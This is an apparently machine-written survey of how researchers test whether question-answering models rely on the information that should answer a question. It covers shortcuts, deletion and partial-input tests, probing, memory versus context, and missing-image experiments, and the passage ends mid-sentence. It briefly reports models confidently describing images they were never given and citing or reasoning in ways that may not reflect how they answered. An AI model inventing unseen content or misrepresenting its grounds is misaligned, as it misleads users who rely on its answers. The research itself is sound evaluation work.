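# Testing whether question-answering models use the information that should answer a question

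## Question-answering models and what it means to use information

Question answering is the branch of language technology that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. By 1961, a program could answer questions about American baseball statistics (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Today's systems are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and developers judge them mostly by how often their answers are right. Some researchers also study whether a system that gives a right answer reached it using the information that makes it right.

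Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, show the difference with a question from SQuAD, a widely used collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The passage introduces Leo Strauss as a political philosopher, then says "He was born in Germany", and later mentions that Strauss wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. The question is "Where was the author of Thoughts of Machiavelli born?" A careful reader identifies the author as Strauss, works out that "he" refers to Strauss (a step called coreference resolution), and answers Germany. A shortcut gives the same answer. A "where" question calls for a place, and of the two places in the passage, Germany and the United States, Germany is nearer to the word "born". The shortcut never establishes who wrote the book, but grading only the answer cannot distinguish it from careful reading.

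### Kinds of question answering

Question-answering tasks differ in what the model receives and in the form of its answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021) sorts the field's datasets by these two differences and uses Einstein's year of birth as a running example. The table below extends that example.

| Kind | What the model receives with the question | Question | Answer |
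|---|---|---|---|
| Span extraction | One passage | When was Einstein born? | "1879", copied from the passage |
| Multiple choice | Answer options, often with a passage | When was Einstein born? (a) 1879 (b) 1880 | (a) |
| From memory | Nothing | When was Einstein born? | "1879", generated |
| From retrieved documents | Documents that a search step has found | When was Einstein born? | "1879", generated or copied |
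| About an image | A picture of a butterfly | What genus does this animal belong to? | *Racta* |

A question's context is the text, table or image that comes with it. In span extraction, the answer must be a stretch of the passage, which makes grading easy but excludes questions whose answer the passage only implies. Multiple choice allows such questions, but as Rogers and colleagues note, a question tests little if the wrong options are easy to rule out.

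Answering from memory is called "closed-book question answering", a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). That paper fine-tuned language models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer without a passage, so every fact had to come from the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component fetches documents and the model uses them as input when it writes its answer. The butterfly question, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), requires both the picture, to identify the insect, and prior knowledge, to name its genus. In one response shown in the paper, the model recognises the right family from the antennae but names the wrong genus.

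Skill at one kind of question answering does not reliably carry over to another. Cheng and colleagues graded fifteen models on four sets of questions. Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6 per cent right from memory and 73.2 per cent with a search tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7 per cent from memory and 69.9 per cent when its answers had to stay within a supplied document. Part of each gap arises because the memory set included only questions that were hard for a group of open models.

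### How a model produces an answer

Many tests of whether models use evidence were developed for encoders, which are networks that turn a text into vectors, and especially for the BERT family. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to fill in masked words in books and Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training it on examples of the task itself.

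To extract a span, BERT takes in the question and the passage as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a marker between the two. Each token can draw on every other token, to its left and to its right, so the vector for "Germany" can reflect both the pronoun before it and the wording of the question. The last layer yields one vector Tᵢ for each token i. Fine-tuning adds just two more vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

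P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. The same formula with E in place of S gives the end. Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end, and at test time, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the program outputs the span from i to j (with i ≤ j) that has the highest total score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ. Nothing here forces the network to resolve "he". Any set of vectors that puts the top score on "Germany" satisfies the training objective equally well.

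A large language model of the GPT or Claude type works from left to right. It receives the question and any context as a single prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. With q for the question and c for the context, the probability of an answer a made up of tokens a₁ to aₙ is the product of the steps:

P(a | q, c) = P(a₁ | q, c) × P(a₂ | q, c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, c, a₁ … aₙ₋₁).

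A generative model can give an answer that appears nowhere in the passage, and it may write out some reasoning first. The probability of each token it generates depends on both its weights and its context, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which of the two supplied the fact.

### Scoring answers

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, graded answers with two measures that are still standard. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's tokens that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's tokens that the model produced: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A pair of phrases from the SQuAD paper shows the difference:

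- Reference answer: "movement of the monsoon trough" (four tokens without the article)
- Model's answer: "monsoon trough" (exact match 0; precision 2/2, recall 2/4, F1 0.67)

When a question has several reference answers, the model's answer is scored against the one it matches best, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance on the SQuAD test set at 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1, both out of 100. Most of the loss came from harmless extra words, as in the monsoon example. Free-form answers vary even more in wording, so recent work often uses a second language model to judge whether an answer is correct.

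All of these methods grade only the answer. BERT's 93.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 was impressive for 2018, but a model could reach that score with either way of finding Strauss's birthplace.

### Use as dependence under intervention

Telling the routes apart requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. A model uses a piece of information X if changing X, with everything else held fixed, would change its answer. If M(q, c) is the model's answer to question q in context c, and c′ is the same context with only X altered, then the model uses X when M(q, c′) differs from M(q, c).

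Suppose someone edits the Strauss passage so that "He was born in Germany" follows a sentence about a friend of Strauss, and a later sentence gives Austria as Strauss's birthplace. A model that resolves the pronoun will switch its answer to Austria, while one that picks the place name nearest to "born" will still answer Germany.

Language models often sample their answers at random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance. To account for this, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, give the model a question with a piece of text that argues for a known answer, then remove the text and sample four new answers. They count the text as influential if the model gave the text's answer at first and gives it at most once in the four retries. They count it as not influential if the model did not give that answer at first, or if it gives the answer again in at least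 three retries. They don't score cases where the answer returns in exactly two retries.

Zhou and colleagues state that their test measures dependence, not internal reliance. Text that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway is classified as non-influential. For example, a model that learned Strauss's birthplace in training will still say Germany if someone deletes the sentence about it, but might say Austria if someone rewrites the sentence. In that case, replacing the sentence would show that the model uses it, but deleting it would not. A claim that a model did or didn't use some information is therefore incomplete without a description of the change used to test it.

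Using information in this sense means more than having it available. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, observe that when retrieval systems fail, the search has often found the right document but the model did not use it.

A model may not use information even when a researcher can read it from the model's internal state. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes while processing an input. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) trained probes on the base-size BERT model to detect where phrases begin. The probes were right 85 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common label. The team then erased from the last layer's activations whatever a linear probe could use to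 detect this, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Probes could also identify fine-grained parts of speech, with 89.5 per cent accuracy, but erasing that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent, while erasing an equal number of random directions left it at 56.5 per cent. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy and importance for prediction were essentially uncorrelated. The phrase result concerns only the last layer, and BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a complementary test, in which researchers copy the probed component from one input into the processing of another and check whether that is enough to change the output.

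A correct citation does not prove that a model used the cited document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that supports the answer. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, and the output would be the same. They consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also has a causal effect on it.

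### Context and parametric memory

In the Berlin example, the answer can come from the context or from parametric memory, the facts that training has stored in the model's weights. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) uses models trained on anonymised text to show where parametric memory comes from. Without a passage, an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model of the LLaMA design answered 39.7 per cent of SQuAD questions correctly, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 1.9 per cent correctly.

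For most models, nobody outside the developer can check which facts the training data contained. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched that text for the answers to SQuAD questions and tested the models on the questions whose answers they found. A 2.2-billion-parameter nanochat model got about 23 per cent right from memory and 78 per cent when given the original passage. In all but the smallest models, accuracy from memory was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty training documents as for answers found in at most five. Memory also helped when the models were given the passage, since they did better on questions whose answers had occurred in training than on other questions.

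The model therefore did not need the passage for nearly a quarter of the questions in that 78 per cent, and its right answers to that quarter are poor evidence that it used the passage.

### Shortcuts and distributions

A shortcut is a cue, such as nearness to the word "born", that predicts the answer in a dataset but does not make it correct. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines a rule that exploits such a cue as one that agrees with the true rule on every training example and has a shorter description. The shorter description helps explain why shortcuts are so common, because a learner that favours simple rules will choose the shorter rule, and no training example will contradict it.

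The test usually doesn't either. Researchers ordinarily shuffle a dataset and set part of it aside, so the test questions are in distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data. Suppose that in a collection of biographies, the place name nearest to "born" is the right answer 95% of the time. The proportion will be about the same in the test portion, so a model that always picks the nearest place name will score about 95%. Out-of-distribution questions come from a different source or are constructed differently, for instance from passages that give the birthplaces of two people. On these questions, the nearest place name may be right much less often, which would lower the model's score.

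In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the objects could appear anywhere.

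The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. They add that larger datasets do not eliminate opportunities for such shortcuts. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore include consistency under such changes in the data among their three criteria for competence, alongside right answers and reliance on relevant information.

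### What is at stake for someone relying on an answer

People ask questions whose answers they do not know, so they can rarely judge the replies. Brink and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer he had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline was held responsible for the misinformation. If anyone could have seen that the reply was not based on the airline's policy, they could have checked it against the policy. The same team tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that answering from the wrong source (memory instead of context, or the reverse) raised error rates by up to 70 per cent, though models that used the right source sometimes still answered wrongly.

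What a model's answer depends on matters even when the answer is correct, because it determines how strong the answer is as evidence. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who suggests an answer and finds that the model agrees. The agreement gives the user some independent support if the model would have said the same without the suggestion, but none if it agreed only because of the suggestion. The model's reply can be identical in both cases.

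## Specifying what each type of question should depend on

Before anyone can test whether a model uses the right information, someone has to say what the right information is. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that researchers stop asking whether a model "understands" language, which nobody has defined well even for humans. They would ask instead whether it reaches its answers through valid ways of finding information and drawing inferences. On their definition, a system has human-level competence at a task if and only if it meets three criteria:

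- It performs the task correctly, which in question answering means giving the right answer.
- It relies mainly on information that a competent human would also find relevant.
- It does both consistently when the data change in ways that would not trouble a competent human.

The third criterion is needed because a model could meet the first two on a limited set of questions by memorising the answers along with a strategy for finding them. The definition allows occasional errors, since humans make them too. It doesn't specify how much reliance counts as "mainly", or which changes don't trouble humans, so test designers have to decide both.

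### From a question to its reasoning steps

The second criterion is too general to test until someone applies it to a particular kind of question. Ray Choudhury and colleagues do this for comparison and coreference by writing down what a careful reader would do. Their comparison question is "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" The context describes *Blind Shaft* as a 2003 film about con artists in the coal mines of northern China, and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* as a 1932 adventure film directed by Charles Brabin. The reader takes three steps:

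1. Interpret the question. "Came out" links a film to its release date, and "earlier" asks for the film with the smaller date.
2. Find the matching information. The reader matches each title in the question to the same title in the context and finds its date, 2003 for *Blind Shaft* and 1932 for *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.
3. Perform the operation. Since min(2003, 1932) = 1932, the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

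The answer should therefore depend on the titles, the two dates and the word "earlier", but not on the coal mines, the director or the order in which the question lists the films.

For coreference, the context is "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the US. He was born in Hawaii", and the question is "Who was born in Hawaii?" The reader interprets the question as asking for a person whose birthplace is Hawaii. Matching "Hawaii" in the question to the same word in the context identifies that person as "he". The operation is to work out that "he" refers to Obama.

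As with the Strauss question, a model could get this right without taking any of the steps, because Obama is the only person in the passage and his birthplace is well known. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether five BERT-family models take such steps. Most behaved as expected on comparison questions, but only when the wording was familiar, and did much worse on coreference.

Other questions require other operations. For example, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separates questions that only require finding a stated fact from those that require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. The table gives an example of each of seven types.

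| Type | Example | What must matter | What must not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | How many blocks are in the Great Pyramid of Giza? | The sentence that gives the number of blocks, and the fact that "it" in that sentence means the pyramid | Other numbers nearby, such as the tonnes of stone laid each day |
| Bridge | Where was the director of *The Mask of Fu Manchu* born? | The sentence that names Charles Brabin as director, and the sentence that gives Brabin's birthplace | Other people's birthplaces, and which place name is nearest to the film's title |
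| Temporal | The rain began after the match ended. Which happened first? | The word "after" | Which event the sentence mentions first |
| Arithmetic | Of fourteen casualties, nine were injured and five died. How many more were injured than died? | The nine, the five, what each number counts, and the subtraction | The fourteen, and any remembered figures from a real accident |
| Multiple choice | Which fallacy is it to argue that a lack of evidence proves something? (a) Appeal to ignorance (b) Equivocation | The meaning of the question and of each option | The position or length of an option |
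| Unanswerable | Where was Strauss's mother born? (asked about the Strauss passage) | The absence of any sentence that gives her birthplace | The presence of place names that could serve as an answer |
| Image | What genus does this butterfly belong to? | The insect's visible features, and knowledge of which genus has them | The usual answer to questions with this wording |

In the bridge question, Brabin is the bridge entity, the unnamed person who links the two hops (steps in the chain of facts).

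A model's response to an unanswerable question should depend on the absence of the information needed to answer it. Since there is nothing relevant to delete, a tester can instead add the missing fact and see whether the model starts to answer. Rogers and colleagues define unanswerable questions as those that nobody could answer from all the information available to the reader. They distinguish these from invalid questions, which a person would reject, such as "At what age can I get a driving license?", which is invalid because it doesn't name a country.

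For image questions, Rogers and colleagues see the main difficulty as ensuring that the answer requires every part of the input. A model may choose the most likely answer from the question's wording alone, or it may ignore the question and name the most prominent object in the picture.

### Explanations, content and skills

Some earlier specifications started elsewhere. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, devised a format for explaining individual answers. One of their questions is "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" The passage names Hayao Miyazaki, who wrote and directed the film, and Diana Wynne Jones, who wrote the novel behind it. The explanation has three parts:

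- Sentence selection: the answer comes from the sentence that describes the film as written and directed by Miyazaki.
- Referential equality: "the film howl's moving castle" in the question and "Howl's Moving Castle" in that sentence refer to the same thing.
- Entailment: if someone wrote and directed a film, that person wrote it.

Every part has to hold. If the question were about the novel, for example, referential equality would fail and the right answer would be Jones. Matching identical words is rarely enough to establish referential equality. In a sample of 100 pairs of phrases that referred to the same thing, only 12 had the same wording in the question and the passage.

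The QED format allows only one answer sentence. Lamm and colleagues found that it fitted 77 per cent of the questions from Google searches that had a valid short answer in the passage. The comparison of the two films would not fit, since each date is in a different sentence. Like a correct citation, a correct QED explanation may not be faithful, and Lamm and colleagues leave open how to measure faithfulness.

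In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) propose first listing what a reader should learn from a text, then writing questions to cover it. For stories, their list has four parts, which are where things are, what happens in what order, what causes events, and why characters act as they do. They complain that people who build datasets mostly look for difficult questions instead, and compare this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises in the gym look hard.

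In one example from Dunietz and colleagues, a dog called Rover runs outside, feels the rain and runs back in. A full answer to why he came in instead of staying put is that running inside puts him inside, where he won't get rained on, and that most dogs prefer not to get rained on. Dunietz and colleagues favour fictional stories because a model cannot have learned what happens in them from other texts.

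They tested this with 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. XLNet, a 2019 language model, had scored about 82 per cent on RACE but got only 37 per cent of the new questions right, while two people averaged 96 per cent. The new questions asked for each piece of information in at least two ways, and XLNet answered every version correctly only 20 per cent of the time. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a benchmark can miss when nobody has specified what it should cover. Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that extracting the right content is not enough, because a model can do so through a poor process.

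Rogers and colleagues classify the skills that questions call for, along five dimensions:

- Inference: drawing a conclusion from premises, with more or less certainty.
- Retrieval: knowing whether an answer exists and where to look for it.
- Interpreting and manipulating input: handling words and numbers, including coreference.
- World modelling: keeping track of space, time, causes and what people believe.
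- Multi-step reasoning: chaining any of these together.

One question can involve several of them. "John wears white, Mary wears black. Who wears darker clothes?" requires knowing what "darker" means and making a deduction.

A model may not need the skill that a question is labeled with, because the dataset may contain a shortcut, such as a word that usually appears when the first option is correct. Rogers and colleagues conclude that whether a question requires a skill depends on the whole dataset as well as the question.

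People also struggle to agree on a specification. According to Rogers and colleagues, neither experts nor crowd workers were particularly good at labelling what type of information a question needs. Three members of Lamm and colleagues' team classified the same 100 examples by whether each had a valid answer and whether the QED format fitted that answer, and pairs of them agreed on an average of only 74 per cent of the examples. Some apparent failures by models may therefore be disagreements about the specification.

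### Necessary and sufficient evidence

Even when people agree on which sentences are relevant, a reader may not need all of them. Evidence is sufficient if a competent reader could derive the answer from it without the rest of the context. A piece of evidence is necessary if the context without it no longer contains sufficient evidence. Suppose that a passage contains these sentences, and the question is where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born:

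- e₁: Leo Strauss wrote *Thoughts on Machiavelli*.
- e₂: Strauss was born in Germany.
- e₃: The author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born in Germany.

Both {e₁, e₂} and {e₃} are sufficient. None of the three sentences is necessary, because a reader can still derive the answer after any one of them is deleted. If the dataset's creators had marked e₁ and e₂ as the reasoning chain, that chain would be sufficient but not necessary, and a model's use of e₃ instead would also be valid.

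*FaithRL* (2026) avoids this complication by assuming that each question has only one reasoning chain. It defines the evidence for a question as the smallest set of facts that a reader needs to answer it. If only one such set exists, and added text never undermines it, then all sufficient evidence must include the whole set, so every fact in it is necessary. But real documents often repeat facts, so a dataset's makers need to check that the assumption holds.

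*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes what a model should do as evidence accumulates. If an answer depends on two facts, the model should usually decline to answer when the context contains only one of them, and should answer once it contains both. It should keep that answer if a distractor is added, unless the new text undermines the evidence.

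A model may also know some of the facts already, so what is necessary for a reader may not be necessary for the model. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, therefore define necessity for a particular model M on a question x. If S* is all the annotated evidence, E_h is the part of it needed for hop h, and a is the correct answer to question q, then

N_h(M, x) = I[M(q, S*) = a] − I[M(q, S* \ E_h) = a],

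where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and S* \ E_h is the evidence with E_h taken out. The result is 1 if the model answers correctly with all the evidence but not without E_h. It is 0 if removing E_h makes no difference to whether the model is right, and −1 if the model is right only after the removal.

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, distinguish conceptual necessity, which depends on what the context contains, from behavioural necessity, which depends on whether a given model still answers correctly after the deletion. They list three ways a model can bypass an annotated chain: recalling the answer, using evidence that nobody annotated, and following a surface cue. Bypasses seem to be common, since DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max kept most of their correct answers on three standard multi-hop benchmarks when one annotated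 step was missing. Unlike a model that uses the other two bypasses, one that uses unannotated evidence may be reading the context properly. If a model still answers correctly after a deletion, a tester should therefore first check whether the remaining text supports the answer.

### Whether a model must use what a human would use

The second criterion of Ray Choudhury and colleagues allows a model to use a pattern that no human has thought of, as long as a competent human would find it relevant after learning about it. In a footnote, they give the example of a system that predicts patients' health using drug interactions that nobody knows about yet. They would count these interactions as new knowledge that experts would then accept, but would reject predictions based on a spurious correlation with the release dates of Marvel films.

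Others might ask only that the pattern work on new data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed how researchers decide that a model should not rely on a correlation and found four kinds of reason: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to unseen data, a human would not use it, or it is harmful. All four could apply to the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token on the X-ray.

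The reasons can also conflict. In one of Bell and Wang's examples, tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. Someone who cares only about accuracy on new data could accept this model. Ray Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that human habits are also an imperfect standard, since even capable students skim texts and fall for superficial cues.

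The best argument for requiring models to use information that people can recognise as relevant is that people need to anticipate failures. A model that predicts tides from the brightness of the night would fail during a week of thick cloud, which darkens the nights without changing the tides. Someone who knew why the model usually worked could foresee this failure, but tests run only on clear nights would not reveal it.

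For questions about a supplied passage, the two views seldom conflict. Germany is the right answer to a question about what the Strauss passage says because of what the sentences mean, which competent readers can recognise, and not because of an undiscovered pattern. Lamm and colleagues similarly argue that a sentence can answer a question about something only if its meaning involves that thing. The model's answer should depend on the same facts as a human's, though the model need not take the same steps in the same order. Models have more room to use unfamiliar but valid patterns in tasks such as medical prediction, where the correct answer depends on the world and not on what a text says.

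### Whether answering from memory is a fault

Suppose a model receives the Strauss passage but answers "Germany" from parametric memory. One view is that this is a fault even though the answer is right. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries* takes this view of grounded systems, which are meant to answer only when the supplied context contains enough evidence. For example, if someone supplies an airline's current policy and asks about refunds, what the model remembers may be out of date or may come from another airline. To check whether a model answers from memory, Tighidet and colleagues include questions that the document does not answer and test whether the model refuses.

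However, nobody can read without using memory. Readers of the story about Rover have to know already that dogs dislike rain, and readers of any passage have to know what some of its words mean. Rogers and colleagues describe datasets whose questions require both the supplied text and common knowledge. Other questions test only memory. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use the fallacy question from the table as an example in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. They note that a person who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" typically could not work out the answer from the question and its options.

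Rogers and colleagues distinguish world knowledge, such as that bananas are yellow, from factual knowledge, such as that Dante was born in Florence. An average person should have a store of world knowledge but needn't know every fact of the second kind. When a question comes with a passage, a reasonable default is for the model to use its own knowledge of language and the world, and take the particular facts from the passage.

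The default should depend on the request. If a user attaches a passage as background and wants to know where Strauss was born, a correct answer from any source is enough. But if the user wants to know what the passage states, the answer should come from the passage, because a model that answers from memory would still answer "Germany" if the passage gave Austria.

Unclear instructions also confuse people. Rogers and colleagues describe a dataset that mixes questions answerable from the text, questions that also need world knowledge, and questions with no answer. People who saw all three kinds struggled to decide whether to make an educated guess or mark a question as unanswerable. Testers therefore need to specify the instruction as well as the evidence. "Where was Strauss born?" and "According to the passage, where was Strauss born?" have the same answer and supporting evidence, but answering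 from memory is a fault only for the second.

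## Removing information to see whether the answer survives

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a piece of information is to remove it and test the model again. A partial-input test removes a whole component, such as the question, the passage or the image. A deletion test removes one piece of supporting evidence and leaves everything else in place. Both tests measure the share of correct answers that remain correct after the removal.

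### Leaving out the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) complained that many creators of reading-comprehension datasets did not report how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage. They trained models on five datasets after scrambling one or the other. One dataset, Who-did-What, asks for the name missing from a news sentence and supplies a second article about the same events. A model that saw only the second article chose the right name 52.2 per cent of the time, against 67.0 per cent for a model that also saw the sentence with the gap. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the real question and to 4.0 without the real passage. SQuAD therefore seems a much better test of reading, though part of the second drop comes from its format, since every answer must be a stretch of the passage.

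Because Kaushik and Lipton trained a new model for each condition, their results show how well a model can learn to answer from incomplete examples. A model trained on complete examples might still use both the question and the passage. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2019) tested such a model, BERT-large fine-tuned on intact data, and in its main experiments altered only the test examples. It applied 12 alterations to ten datasets, with each alteration designed to remove the information that one reading skill depends on. Dropping function words such as "the" and "of" from the passages destroys much of the grammar, yet BERT kept 89.2 per cent of its original score on average. When the words in each sentence were shuffled, it kept 78.5 per cent.

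Success after an alteration is stronger evidence than failure. If BERT still answers correctly, at least one model can answer the question without the removed information. If BERT fails, another model might still succeed, or BERT may be failing because the altered input is unfamiliar. When the team trained BERT on shuffled sentences as well, the model kept 91.8 per cent of its original score, so most of the earlier loss was not due to missing information.

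Models sometimes answer correctly even when a person could no longer find grounds for the answer in the passage. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 questions from RACE, the collection of English exams, that BERT had answered correctly, and shuffled all the words in each passage. BERT still got 75 per cent of them right, but human annotators could find grounds for an answer in only 30 per cent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that BERT was using cues in the answer options.

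### Answering from the options alone

A harsher test for multiple-choice questions is to show the model only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did this with 12 large language models and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Every model scored well above random guessing. GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. Letting the models reason before they answered significantly raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models could also see the question.

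Balepur and colleagues dispute the usual view that results like this prove a flaw in the benchmark or the model. They base this on 180 written reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B on ARC. In some, the model relied on a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others it recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves (such as spiders eating grass), or worked out what the question must have been. When a trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the meaning of the real question in 83 per cent of the successful cases and 9 per cent of the failures. On MMLU the figures were 77 and 13 per cent.

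A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In one check, the team found that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning trace more than 90 per cent of the time. This shows that the traces agree with the answers, but not that they caused them, and the team treats the traces only as soft evidence. The team also cannot rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, though none of the guesses matched the original wording exactly.

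Changing an option can show more directly that a cue mattered. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, the car engine, because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the team replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model picked the glass bottle.

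*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tries to separate the two kinds of success automatically. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and another language model judges whether the guess means the same as the original. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option and fail to recover the question. Suppose the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model has used a shortcut if it picks the soda can because it is the only drink, but not if it notices that the other three don't degrade and infers that the question is about recycling. With GPT-5 as the judge, the tool agreed with human annotators on 82 per cent of the validation questions. It would also report no shortcut if a model recovered the question from memory, so it separately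 searches the web for each item. It found 47 per cent of the items in TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark, online.

When a model answers correctly from the options alone, whether that is a flaw depends on what the tester wants to know. A model that infers a question about recycling from the options and answers it correctly has shown some knowledge of recycling, which may be all the benchmark is meant to measure. But because the model didn't need the text of the question, a correct answer to that item is poor evidence that it read the question.

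Shallow cues do not explain every high score. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration got 94.8 per cent right. A classifier that used only surface features of the questions got 34.4 per cent, about the same as always choosing the longest option.

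### Leaving out the image

Vision-language models often answer questions about images they haven't been sent. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models without any images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time on average. For instance, when asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, BYR 3342.

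The same team then ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks. The team kept the usual prompts, some of which refer to "the provided image", but left out the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with images. The team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, this model beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Like the models that Kaushik and Lipton trained, it shows how well a model can score on a dataset with part of the input missing.

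A model's score without the image also depends on how the prompt is worded. In a further experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. It scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. On one of these, MMMU-Pro, it scored lower when guessing in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, higher in five, and the same in two. The team suggests that a model answering as if it had the image draws on patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. However, the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, and the team did not examine the model's internal workings, so the cause remains uncertain. Benchmark makers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by asking a model to guess, and this method will miss some of them.

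Other benchmarks depend much more on the image. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people write questions about what an image or video clip implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, and kept 522 of 3,466 questions after three rounds of review. Models answer in their own words, and each answer must meet every criterion that the question's author set. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6 per cent with the images and clips and 6.6 per cent without them. Without them, it passed only four questions on all three attempts, and most of its successes were on questions with two possible answers.

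On the Spanish exams, too, right answers to image questions depended on the images. The odds of a right answer on these questions were about a third of the odds on other questions when García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón supplied the images, and about a ninth when they withheld them. At these ratios, a model that got 90 per cent of the other questions right would get about 75 per cent of the image questions right with the images and about 50 per cent without them.

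### Correcting for chance

The figure of 70 to 80 per cent in *Mirage* divides accuracy without the image by accuracy with it. This ratio makes images look less important than they are, because a model that guesses at random on multiple-choice questions still gets some right. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy expected by chance from both figures:

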